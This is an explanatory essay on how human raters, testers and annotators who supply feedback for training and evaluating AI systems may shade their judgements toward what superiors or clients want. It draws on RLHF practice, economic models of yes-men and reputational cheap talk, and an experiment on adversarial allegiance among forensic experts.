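# How the wish to please superiors biases the human feedback used to train and oversee AI

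## What human feedback is and when pleasing a superior counts as bias

Human feedback consists of people's judgements of what an AI system produces, which developers use to train the system and to decide whether it is fit for release. Some of these people are raters, who compare or score the system's answers; others are testers, auditors and report writers, who describe its behaviour in prose. Nearly all of them work for somebody. A reviewer marks their work, an outsourcing company pays them, and a client or manager decides whether they get more. They therefore have a reason to report what the person above them seems to want, even if they think otherwise. A report made for that reason introduces an error into the system trained on it or the decision based on it. Here, "reporter" means anyone who gives such feedback, and "superior" means whoever decides a reporter's pay, score or continued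 work.

### How a choice becomes training data

The most common form of feedback is a comparison, in which a rater reads two replies from a model and marks one as better. This record is called a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training method of that name (RLHF), gives an example pair of replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt reply says that the user will be fine and should practise the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply sympathises, then suggests practising once, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting.

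The best-documented early use of such labels is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. To save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by just one contractor each. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second AI model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. They then trained the policy, the model that users talk to. The policy wrote responses to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure made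 high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The reward model replaced the contractors at this last stage, so no human labelled anything.

The formula that links choices to scores is much older than chatbots. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing preference labels, cites the 1952 article in *Biometrika* by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry that gave it their names. Write W for the warm reply and B for the blunt one:

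P(W ≻ B) = e^(r_W) / (e^(r_W) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_W − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers W to B. The symbols r_W and r_B are the scores of the two replies, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 in favour of the warm reply gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. In training, the developer already has the raters' choices and adjusts the reward model so that its scores make those choices as probable as possible. If six raters in ten picked the warm reply, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.4.

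The formula has no term for why a rater chose a response, so a label moves the scores by the same amount whether it records her own taste or her guess about the client's. The formula also leaves out how strongly she preferred the response. Lambert describes an early project that gave raters an eight-step scale, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and then reduced every answer to a win or loss for training. So a rater who slightly prefers the blunt reply but marks the warm one departs only a little from her own preference, yet the label used to train the reward model is completely reversed.

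Developers now use AI models to produce many of these labels. Lambert writes that the synthetic labels do about as well as human ones in academic comparisons. But the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and they still rely on people to establish right answers at the limit of the models' abilities.

### Who stands above the rater

The company that trains the model often does not manage the raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies choose values and data, quotes Anthropic as saying that several data work platforms engage and manage the workers who select preferred outputs for Claude 3. Anthropic made a similar statement about Claude 4. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and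 the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones, so the vendor quickly learns which labels the buyer keeps.

The vendor itself has more layers. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and carried out 24 interviews there and elsewhere in the industry. Annotators were at the bottom of the hierarchy. Reviewers checked their work, quality analysts checked the reviewers, and some companies put team leaders and project managers in between. Staff passed doubts up the same chain, from annotator to reviewer to leader to quality analyst, and the client had the last word. The annotators labelled car damage and faces, and the researchers chose firms with a traditional management structure, so the study is better evidence of how the hierarchy is organised than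 of how raters of chatbot replies behave within it.

Written reports can also pass through several levels of superiors. A tester finds that a model gives dangerous advice when a user insists, and writes a paragraph about it. A team leader edits the paragraph, a manager condenses twenty of them into a page, and an executive reads the page before deciding on a release. An outside auditor has fewer superiors but may be paid by the company under examination. Sometimes the same workers produce both labels and reports. The Anthropic statement lists adversarial testing for safety weaknesses among the tasks of the workers who also pick preferred outputs. A label is combined with thousands of others to fit a score, whereas somebody reads a report and acts on it.

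### Shading, and what merely looks like it

Suppose the rater thinks the blunt reply is better because it is shorter and a frightened person could act on it at midnight. But she has the impression that the client likes warmth, so she marks the warm one. This is shading, which means moving a report away from one's sincere judgement towards what one believes the superior wants. The sincere judgement is what she would say if nothing depended on the superior's reaction. Because the definition compares her actual report with that hypothetical one, she is shading even if the warm reply is in fact better or the client never preferred warmth. Shading by a rater is usually called rater sycophancy. It is distinct from model sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

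A careless rater might also pick the warm reply, perhaps because it came first on the screen. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unreliable answers in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator scored a reply that just repeated the prompt at 47 once and 1 another time. A second gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 cases in which a person rated identical content very differently, they classed 25 as answers with no opinion behind them, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as measurement failures such as misreading, and one as a real but unsettled view. Their scheme, which they do not claim is exhaustive, has no category for pleasing a superior. Their test would probably miss this bias too, because it detects people who contradict themselves, and a rater who always picks the warm reply to please the client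 is consistent.

Lack of skill produces honest errors. A rater may not see that "stop overthinking" is useless advice to someone in a panic, and so confidently choose the blunt reply. Training might change her label, but promising that no reviewer would see it would not.

Other people simply like the warm reply better. Such disagreement is ordinary. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that the researchers in an earlier project on summarising text agreed with one another at about the same rate. We can therefore infer little from whether a label matches the majority.

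Written instructions are the hardest to distinguish from shading, because they also lead raters to set their own taste aside. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked three groups of 20 annotators which of 200 Twitter posts were hateful. Average agreement was 73.9% in the group that gave a personal view, 72.5% in the group that had only a short definition of hate speech, and 93.7% in the group that had detailed guidelines. The higher agreement in the last group came from a document that anyone could read. If a client's guidelines say to prefer the warmer reply whenever a user is distressed, a rater who marks the warm reply is answering the question the client asked, and is sincerely judging which reply fits the rule.

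Shading happens in cases the guidelines don't cover. Röttger and colleagues note that no guideline covers every case, and annotators have to use their own judgement in the rest. A rater whose score depends on a reviewer can instead go by what she guesses the reviewer would decide. How often raters do this is an empirical question. Lambert lists whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values among the field's open problems. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences they trained on reflected the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that this was a paid job, but they did not measure how much each mattered.

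### When matching the client is the job

Whether the warm label is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted from the rater. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles a rater might have: extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to the many cases the designers have no time to decide. The rater should answer as she thinks the designers would, and they may overrule her whenever they disagree. InstructGPT comes close to this. Ouyang and colleagues state that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they chose labellers partly for agreeing with them. If the designers would pick the warm reply, then a label favouring it is correct, and calling that label biased would be a mistake, because the designers are paying raters to match their judgement.

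The rater can still guess wrongly what the designers want. She seldom meets them and deals instead with a reviewer, and a reviewer who happens to like warmth can pull her labels away from what the designers want. Coyne also observes that designers may want the labels to track something outside them, such as an objective standard or the views of a community, and guesses about their own taste would not give them that.

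A developer can also misdescribe the labels after collecting them. Suppose raters hired to match the designers' judgments produce ten thousand labels in favour of warm replies. Those labels are evidence that the raters can match the designers, not that people like warm replies. A developer that presents them as a finding about human preferences is reporting its own opinion. Coyne calls a public description that does not fit how the pipeline works "misattribution", and he worries that it lets responsibility for harm appear to pass from the designers to the raters.

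On the evidence model, raters give the designers information the designers lack. This may be a fact, such as whether the advice in a reply would help a nervous speaker. A label shaded to please the client then does straightforward damage, because the rater has withheld a relevant opinion. The information may instead be what a community prefers, and then the right label depends largely on how the question is worded. If the rater is asked for her own preference as one member of a representative sample, she should mark the blunt reply. If she is asked which reply most people would like, she can mark the warm one, provided that is her honest estimate of what most people, rather than the client, would like.

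On the authority model, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves, much as a small legislature would. For them to have this right, Coyne says, they must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer probably has to consent to their having this power. A rater who votes the way the developer wants hands the decision back to the developer, even though the vote is recorded as the public's. Coyne calls mixing the authority and extension models inconsistent, because choosing and correcting raters for agreement removes the independence that their authority depends on.

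For matters of style, Coyne recommends extension, possibly with some evidence about customers mixed in, arguing that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. The panicking presenter is thus close to the most favourable case for conformity. But the two replies differ in advice as well as tone, and one label covers both. If the warm reply also recommended a calming medicine at the wrong dose, a rater who marked it as better because the client likes warmth would be rewarding a dangerous mistake. Dosage is Coyne's own example of a question that calls for evidence. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, each under the model that suits it.

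Existing projects are rarely so clear. The InstructGPT instructions told labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne remarks that a labeller could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own sense of the words. Anthropic's early work instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them for agreement, but kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which in Coyne's view diluted the workers' judgement with the researchers'. A rater in either project could slant her labels to please her superiors and believe in good faith that she was doing what the job required. The instructions seem at least as much at fault as the rater.

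### The objection that every label serves a client

The fieldwork of Miceli and colleagues raises a more radical doubt about whether pleasing the client can count as bias at all. At both companies, and among the managers they interviewed elsewhere, people defined quality as doing what the client expects. One team in Buenos Aires had an unusually free hand because a prospective client, who wanted a count of the vehicles entering a petrol station sorted by type, let the annotators choose the types. Even then, the quality analyst described the work as trying to guess what the client would value most. One could argue that if labels are made to order from start to finish, pleasing the client is simply the job, and the wish to please has no independent judgement to distort.

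The premise is largely right, but it shows only that clients set the questions, not that they should supply the answers. A house buyer pays a surveyor and decides which house to inspect, and the surveyor serves the buyer by reporting damp that the buyer hoped not to hear about. Whenever a client wants to find something out, serving the client's purpose is different from matching the answer the client expects. This applies to a developer that collects labels to learn which replies help users, and to an executive who reads a safety report before a release. When the client only wants its own taste applied, the two are the same, and there is nothing wrong with conforming, which is already part of the extension model.

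Röttger and colleagues also see an advantage in written guidelines because they make the belief behind a dataset public, so others can dispute it. A rater's private guess about the client leaves no such record. Miceli and colleagues found that the steps of annotation were largely undocumented, and they want dataset documentation to state whose reasoning lies behind the categories and who resolved disagreements. Their proposal makes sense only if one can, at least sometimes, tell the client's contribution from the annotator's.

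But sometimes one cannot. A reviewer in Buenos Aires recalled being entirely sure of her reading on one project until the client rejected the work, and she then concluded that she had been wrong all along. Most of the annotators in the study found the client's categories self-evident. The raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' data who had no opinion until somebody asked for one may also adopt the client's view, since a hint about the client's taste could easily give them an opinion. Once a rater has adopted that view as her own, she would give the same label even if the client had no power over her. By the definition she is not shading, but a developer that wanted her independent judgement still doesn't get it.

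## Why paying for agreement produces agreement

Workers can end up echoing their boss even when he wants independent opinions and nobody enjoys flattering him. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) traced this to the way firms pay for work whose quality only a supervisor can judge. Prendergast wrote about ordinary employees, but a rater who depends on a reviewer is in much the same position.

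### How the yes man comes about

Suppose a boss needs to know a number, such as how useful a chatbot's reply would be to the person who asked for it. He hires a worker to study the reply, and the harder she works, the more accurate her estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own, but nobody will ever learn the true number. He therefore has no right answer to compare her report with, as *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains in its summary of the model. He can only pay her more the closer her estimate is to his. If he employs several workers, he can also pay each of them for coming close to the others, which makes the scheme related to peer prediction.

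This works well as long as the worker has no idea what the boss thinks. Their estimates then have only the truth in common, so her best way to match his is to work hard and report what she finds. But workers usually pick up some hint of the boss's view, perhaps from a remark or from the last report he sent back. A worker with such a hint earns more by moving her report towards his view. She may also spend working time finding out more about his opinion, which doesn't help him because he already knows it.

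A client pays for agreement when a rater's pay depends on a reviewer's score or on gold questions, which are test items whose answers someone chose in advance.

### An illustration in numbers

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, and it is simpler than Prendergast's model. Call the true value θ, and suppose that beforehand no value looks likelier than any other, which statisticians call a flat prior. The worker sees s and h, and the boss sees b:

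s = θ + e₁ (the worker's own signal)

b = θ + e₂ (the boss's signal)

h = b + e₃ (the worker's hint of the boss's signal)

The three errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance (average squared size) of 1. The boss cuts the worker's pay in proportion to the squared gap between the worker's report and b, so the worker reports her best guess of b.

Her own signal differs from b by two errors, hers and the boss's, so as a guide to b it has a variance of 2. The hint differs from b by one error and has a variance of 1. The best guess weights each guide by one divided by its variance. That gives 1/2 for the signal and 1 for the hint, or one-third and two-thirds once the weights add up to one:

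r = s/3 + 2h/3

If she had reported s, the gap between report and boss would have had a variance of 2. With r, the variance of the gap falls to 2/9 + 4/9, or 0.67. The report's own error is e₁/3 + 2(e₂ + e₃)/3, and its variance is 1/9 + 8/9, which is 1, the same as for s. So an inspector who somehow knew the truth, and compared her reports with it, would find her exactly as accurate as an honest worker. (This depends on the boss and the worker being equally good judges. If the boss were worse, her reports would become less accurate too.)

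The loss appears when the boss combines the report with what he already knows. If she had reported s, he could have averaged it with his own signal b and cut his error variance to 0.5. But her report r contains two-thirds of his own error, which cannot cancel the same error in b, so the average of r and b has an error variance of 0.83.

Knowing how she shades her report does not help him. He can subtract his own view from it, since 3r − 2b = s + 2e₃, but the noise in her hint remains, so the resulting signal has an error variance of 5. Combining that signal optimally with b again gives an error variance of 0.83.

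| What the worker reports | Variance of gap between report and boss | Report's own error variance | Boss's error variance after combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own signal, s | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Her best guess of the truth, 2s/3 + h/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Her best guess of the boss's view, s/3 + 2h/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 |
| The hint alone, h | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A worker with nobody to please might still give the report in the second row, because the boss's opinion is evidence about the truth and it is sensible to use it. Her report is then more accurate than s, but the boss ends up slightly worse off because he already knew his own opinion and wanted her evidence. So a little of the loss comes from reasonable deference, and the rise from 0.56 to 0.83 comes from the pay.

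A boss who measures quality by agreement will think things have improved. If he assumes that he and the worker make independent errors of equal size, a gap with a variance of 0.67 implies an error variance of 0.33 for each of them and 0.17 for their average. The true error variance of their average is five times as large. Hiring more workers does not solve the problem. If many workers shade their reports this way, their separate errors average out but his does not, and the average report approaches θ/3 + 2b/3. Its error variance does not fall below 0.44 however many workers he hires, whereas the average of honest reports would approach the truth.

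### Why effort and conformity come together

If the boss paid a flat wage instead of paying for agreement, the worker would have no reason to shade her rating toward the boss's view, but she would also have no reason to study the reply. Prendergast's central point is that the wish to conform arises from the firm's need to make people work. The firm can reward only how closely her rating matches the boss's view, and she can improve the match either by studying the reply or by learning what the boss thinks.

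In the illustration, suppose that laziness raises the error variance of the worker's signal from 1 to 4. Without the hint, this raises the variance of the gap from 2 to 5 and costs her a good deal of pay. With the hint, it raises the variance only from 0.67 to 0.83, so the boss would have to make the reward for closeness eighteen times as large to keep hard work as attractive as it was without the hint. That would also make her reward for finding out more about him eighteen times as large. Halving the variance of the noise in her hint would reduce the variance of the gap by 0.27, which is more than she gains by working hard on the reply.

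A firm may therefore prefer weaker incentives. If a worker on a flat wage does the minimum and honestly reports a signal with an error variance of 4, her boss can combine it with his own signal to get an error variance of 0.8. The diligent worker who shades her report leaves him with 0.83, and he also has to pay her a bonus. Prendergast showed that firms may do best without incentive contracts, so that their workers stay honest. He also showed that the inefficiency arises even when workers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average pay. This gave economists, who often explain weak incentive pay by workers' dislike of risk, a separate explanation. Prendergast also expected firms with this problem to centralise more decisions.

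Paying raters a flat wage removes the incentive to agree only if keeping their jobs doesn't depend on agreement. A vendor that pays every rater the same hourly rate but drops those with low reviewer scores is still paying for agreement.

Weaker incentives are not always the remedy. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins found that competing for promotion turns employees into yes men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. In that case, the firm may respond by making the prize larger. Directly monitoring supervisors' decisions can also create yes men, according to Prendergast and Topel (1993) in *Favoritism in Organizations*. They argued that this is partly why firms whose supervisors reward their favourites will make pay less sensitive to performance and fall back on bureaucratic rules.

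The Overcoming Bias post raises an objection to Prendergast's account. A boss who wants honest effort should hide his opinion until the report is in, but bosses surrounded by yes men typically make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. A middle manager may then want conformity even though the organisation loses by it. This seems plausible for annotation companies of the kind Miceli and colleagues visited, where quality analysts check the reviewers who check the annotators. A reviewer whose annotators keep disagreeing with her might look like the problem. Prendergast's model is still useful because it shows that conformity can arise even under a boss who does not want it.

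### Contracts that would restore honest reports

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that the firm in Prendergast's model was using the wrong contract. They showed that under what they call an integrity contract, the worker both exerts effort and reports truthfully, and the firm does as well as if effort and honesty did not conflict.

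In the illustration, suppose the boss asks the worker for two numbers, her own signal s and her impression h of his view. He works out s/3 + 2h/3 and pays her according to how close the result comes to b. She has no reason to misstate either number, because his formula already shades her signal toward his view by the amount that earns her most. Hard work still raises her pay, and the boss now sees s itself, so his error variance returns to 0.5. Her honesty is somewhat fragile, though, because she would neither gain nor lose by overstating s by 2 and understating h by 1.

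Paying for agreement destroys information when the worker can give only one answer, as when a rater clicks on the better of two replies, but it need not if she can say separately what she thinks and what she expects the boss to think. For this two-number scheme to work, the boss has to know how noisy each source is and stick to the formula. If the worker suspects that a frank report of her own view will count against her when he decides whom to keep, she again has a reason to shade it.

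Acting on what he hears creates a further difficulty for the boss. Levitt and Snyder (1997) studied workers who see early signs that a project is failing. A boss who cancels the project because of those signs never learns how it would have turned out, so he has less evidence of how hard the worker tried. He has to reward workers for reporting bad news, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. A manager who stops a release because of a safety tester's warning is in the same position, because nobody will see whether the model would have done harm.

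### When the truth comes out later

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that the problem in Prendergast's firm, where nobody ever learns the right answer, generally remains even when the truth is later revealed. "Cheap talk" is economists' term for statements that the speaker can make without effort or expense but cannot prove. In the model, an expert receives a private signal about the world and reports to an evaluator, who later sees the truth and compares it with the report to judge the expert's ability. The expert has no stake in the decision and no wish to agree with anyone. She only wants to look well informed, and at first she knows no more about her own ability than the evaluator does.

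In the simplest case, a tester reports whether a model will cause an incident after release, and her tests point to either an incident or safety. Suppose her tests are right 70% of the time on average, and everyone starts out 80% sure that the model is safe. If her tests point to an incident, the chance that the model is safe falls to 63% by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. "Safe" is still more likely to prove right, so she says "safe". She would say the same if her tests had pointed to safety, so the manager learns nothing from her report, although he would surely have wanted to know that the chance of an incident had risen from 20% to 37%. Asking for a percentage instead of a verdict would not help, because she would give whichever percentage made her look like a tester with reassuring results.

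In this case the expert can still report honestly if prior opinion is balanced enough. If her tests are right 70% of the time, she can report truthfully when the initial chance of safety is between 30% and 70%. But this depends on there being only two possible signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that when the signal can take any value on a scale, full honesty is impossible for almost any combination of prior beliefs and preferences. If the evaluator took every report at face value, some signals would make a better impression than others, and the expert would claim to have seen one of those. In their main examples, she moves her report towards what everyone expected in advance, because an extreme report is more likely to look like the product of a bad signal.

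A rational evaluator allows for this, so he is not misled on average, but he receives a coarser message than the expert could have sent. In an earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), Ottaviani and Sørensen found that an expert could credibly convey only the direction of her information and not its strength. A developer that takes labels at face value when training a reward model makes no such allowance, so it could be misled as well as underinformed.

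Experts are fully honest in two special cases. The first is when nobody has any prior information, so there is no expected answer to drift towards. The second is when the expert's signal is either exactly right or pure noise. Any other report then has no chance of being exactly right, so she may as well report her signal. A suitable schedule of payments could also restore honesty, at a cost. Adding more experts would not help if their signals are independent given the truth, because each faces the same temptation as if she were alone, even if she cares how she ranks against the others. Experts who know how good they are still lean towards the expected answer if the evaluator thinks they are reporting their raw signals, though the more able ones lean less. If he thinks they are reporting their considered estimates, they exaggerate instead.

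In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani recreated this situation in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the state of the world was more uncertain and when evaluators expected them to tell the truth. The experiment also produced behaviour that the standard theory does not predict.

### Lying to keep one's credibility

An adviser may misreport her views even when she wants exactly what her superior wants. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend affirmative action so that he keeps listening to her.

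The model has two rounds, and a safety tester can stand in for the social scientist. In each round a new AI model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the tester's evidence is right three times in four. The manager decides how cautious to be, and then everyone learns whether the AI model was dangerous. The manager thinks the tester is equally likely to share the manager's aims or to be an alarmist, who wants as much caution as possible whatever the tests show.

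In the last round, neither kind of tester has a reputation left to protect, so the good tester reports what she found and the alarmist says "dangerous". The manager pays more attention to a warning the more he trusts the tester, so both kinds of tester want his trust when that round begins. Because the alarmist still says "dangerous" more often than the good tester does in the first round, a warning then damages the tester's reputation even when it proves correct. If both rounds matter equally to the alarmist, the alarmist always says "dangerous". In that case, by Morris's formulas, a correct warning lowers the manager's belief that the tester is good from 50% to 43%, and a wrong one lowers it to 20%. Saying "safe" raises it to 100%, whatever happens next.

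A good tester who finds danger must weigh a better decision now against more influence later. With these numbers, honest reporting breaks down once the second decision matters about twelve times as much as the first. Morris proved that if the future matters enough, the first report conveys no information. As good testers say "safe" more often to protect themselves, the manager learns less from hearing it, so each further lie does less harm to his decision. Everyone may end up worse off, including the tester who lied to be useful later.

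In this model, the adviser is honest when the present decision matters enough compared with future ones. She can also be honest when her information is perfect, or when she can later prove what she saw. Morris's problem therefore concerns soft judgements more than findings that somebody else can reproduce. It arises when the superior suspects a bias in one known direction. If he fears instead that the adviser wants the opposite of whatever he wants, telling the truth doesn't harm a good adviser's reputation.

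The suspected bias therefore determines which way an adviser lies. A manager who worries about alarmists will hear too few warnings from good testers. A regulator who suspects that company-paid auditors are too lenient may hear exaggerated complaints from an honest one, even if the regulator would have preferred good news. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) examines experts who say apparently incorrect things, the reverse of Morris's case.

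Hiding the first report from whoever receives the second could remove the motive, but Morris shows that it also gives up two benefits. The alarmist may give less slanted advice when his reputation is at stake, and the manager learns from the first round whom to trust. Whether protecting the good adviser's honesty is worth losing these benefits depends on how large each effect is.

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes another well-meaning adviser. She knows the merits of several projects and shares her principal's preferences, except that she ignores what the principal would gain by rejecting them all. When rejection is moderately attractive, she recommends the project that will look better to the principal, even if another would be better for both of them. A tester who wants at least one safety fix to go ahead might likewise recommend the one most likely to be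 approved.

### When the superior's decision is the prize

None of these reporters needs a personal stake in the decision, but many real ones have one. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used such stakes to help explain why firms do not grow without limit. They argued that the head office of a huge firm cannot realistically be expected to step into its divisions' affairs only when that would help. Anyone with the authority to intervene can also intervene wrongly, and a wrong intervention may greatly benefit somebody. The people affected will therefore spend time and money trying to bring it about or prevent it. Economists call the costs of these efforts influence costs.

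This account assumes only that the superior has discretion and that the people below him have a stake in how he uses it. He doesn't need to hold an opinion or score anyone's reports. A vendor's team leader who hopes the client will extend a project has a reason to report that the labelling is going well, even if she doesn't know what the client thinks of the labels. The report does harm even if the client isn't fooled, because the client has still paid for the hours spent polishing it.

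Reporters lose this motive when they have nothing to gain or lose from the decision, or when a fixed rule settles it and no report can change the result. But Milgrom and Roberts point out that restricting the authority to intervene also prevents some interventions that would have helped. If a client could not choose which raters to keep, raters would have less reason to please it, but the client would also have to keep the careless ones.

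## Evidence that subordinates and hired experts shade their reports

The models of yes men predict when subordinates would gain from shading their reports, but not whether they actually do it. Since the 1960s, organisational researchers have studied what employees keep from their bosses. Psychologists have tested expert witnesses, who are usually hired by one side in a court case. Unlike many AI raters, most of these people knew who their superior was and had met him. Whether the findings apply to raters therefore depends on why people shaded their reports. An employee may fear punishment, hope for promotion, or dislike giving bad news. He may also come to share his employer's view without noticing.

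### What employees tell their bosses

Read (1962) measured how closely industrial managers and their bosses agreed about the managers' problems. They agreed less when the manager was keen on promotion, especially if he distrusted his boss. Ambitious managers have an obvious reason to hide their difficulties from the person who decides whether to promote them. But they may also differ from other managers in many ways, and a boss who listens badly may end up both distrusted and ill informed. O'Reilly (1978) avoided part of this problem by varying trust in a laboratory. People given reason to distrust the recipient of their message withheld more information, especially information that reflected badly on them.

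Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, reviewed this early work and cited Athanassiades (1973) for the view that employees filter what they tell their superiors to protect themselves. They concluded that employees probably filter most when they want promotion and distrust their supervisor, though they acknowledged that the evidence on this is inconsistent.

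People also hold back bad news from someone who has no power over them. Rosen and Tesser (1970) gave volunteers a message to pass to a stranger, and the volunteers passed on good news more readily than bad. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum". The stranger could not punish or promote anyone, so the experiment isolates courtesy, or at least the discomfort of bringing bad news. Milliken and colleagues think hierarchy makes the effect stronger. The effect seems to weaken when people communicate by computer. In *Straight Talk*, a laboratory experiment, 117 people gave good or bad news to a supposed student, and those who typed the bad news softened it less than those who spoke.

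Software project managers have to report to their superiors regularly, so they cannot simply say nothing. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed such managers and estimated that 60% of status reports were biased, twice as often towards optimism as towards pessimism. A manager might shade a report towards pessimism because exaggerating early trouble lowers expectations, and the manager may then look better when the project is finished. The estimate relies on what managers said about their own reports, though, and some may not have recognised or admitted their bias.

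Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, financial services, pharmaceuticals and other industries, for 25 to 45 minutes each, about what they keep from their bosses and why. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise something important with a boss. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, 23% said they were not, and the rest could speak only to certain people or about certain things. The subject they most often avoided was the performance of a colleague or superior, which 37.5% mentioned, while 35% had kept quiet about problems in how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it. One employee of a non-profit organisation said that he and his colleagues generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process.

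Their most frequent reason was fear of being seen as complainers or troublemakers and damaging relationships they needed. One man in information systems had raised a concern about some policies and been told to shut up. He said he couldn't risk his job, and that this had made him a "yes man". A single reaction from above was enough to make him one, even though he did not describe anyone grading his work on whether it agreed with their views, as happens in Prendergast's model.

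These interviews are good evidence of what employees fear, but poor evidence of how often they stay silent. Someone who kept quiet once in four years, the average time these employees had held their jobs, counts the same as someone who does it weekly. The researchers also recruited everyone from part-time MBA classes at one city university. They described the study as being about speaking to superiors about problems, which may have attracted people who had such experiences to report. Staying silent is also more like a safety tester leaving a finding out of a report than a rater choosing between two replies. The rater has to choose one, so if the right choice would displease someone, she can avoid that only by marking the wrong one.

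### An experiment that varied who hired the expert

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) gave two groups of forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts, the same files to judge and changed only whom they were working for. None of the studies above did this. Their experiment is also the closest match to data labelling in this literature, because the experts scored each file under published rules.

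The researchers offered experienced clinicians a free two-day workshop on two standard instruments. In return, according to UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, they agreed to do paid consulting for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large number of sex offenders. With one instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the clinician scores traits such as lack of remorse, for a total of up to 40 points. The other, the Static-99R, estimates the risk of reoffending mostly from facts such as age and previous convictions, so it leaves less to judgement.

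According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 clinicians from 15 states took the training, and 108 came back three weeks later to score files for $100 each. They first met a retired attorney who had become a professor. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence, then gave each a matching pep talk of about 15 minutes and left. The experts then scored the same files, drawn from real cases with the names removed. Only four guessed that the job was a deception.

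On the three main files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024), a master's thesis that counts 99 participants in the experiment, gives effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.55 to 0.85 for the statistically significant PCL-R differences. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, these values mean that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would outscore a randomly chosen defence expert between 65% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. On the Static-99R, the effect sizes were 0.14 to 0.42, or 54% to 62%, and the differences were not statistically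 significant.

The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29% of these pairs, and that normal variation would produce so large a gap in that direction less than 3% of the time. Comparing these figures probably exaggerates the effect of allegiance, because the 3% seems to assume that experts are as consistent as they are in research settings, where two people scoring the same offender come within two points of each other 92% of the time. The experts here varied more. If the average gap was three points and the effect size about 0.7, the typical spread within each side was about 4.3 points, and two experts on the same side would differ by more than six points in a given direction about 16% of the time. On this rough calculation, allegiance raised the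 share of large gaps from 16% to 29%, and the other large gaps came from differences between individual experts. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) also treats such differences as a separate source of unreliability.

Averaging the opinions of more experts would cancel out individual differences between them, but not a bias toward the side that hired them all. Courts hear from experts on two sides, whose biases may partly offset each other. When all the raters work for one AI developer, there is no opposing group to offset any bias they share.

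### What the experiment isolates

This experiment assigned experts to sides at random, so its partisan scores could not be explained by lawyers choosing experts who already agreed with them, as earlier findings from real trials could be. Both sides' experts also received identical files, so they had the same facts about the offender. Pacific Standard reports that the gaps did not depend on the experts' experience, their specialty or their attitude to sex offenders.

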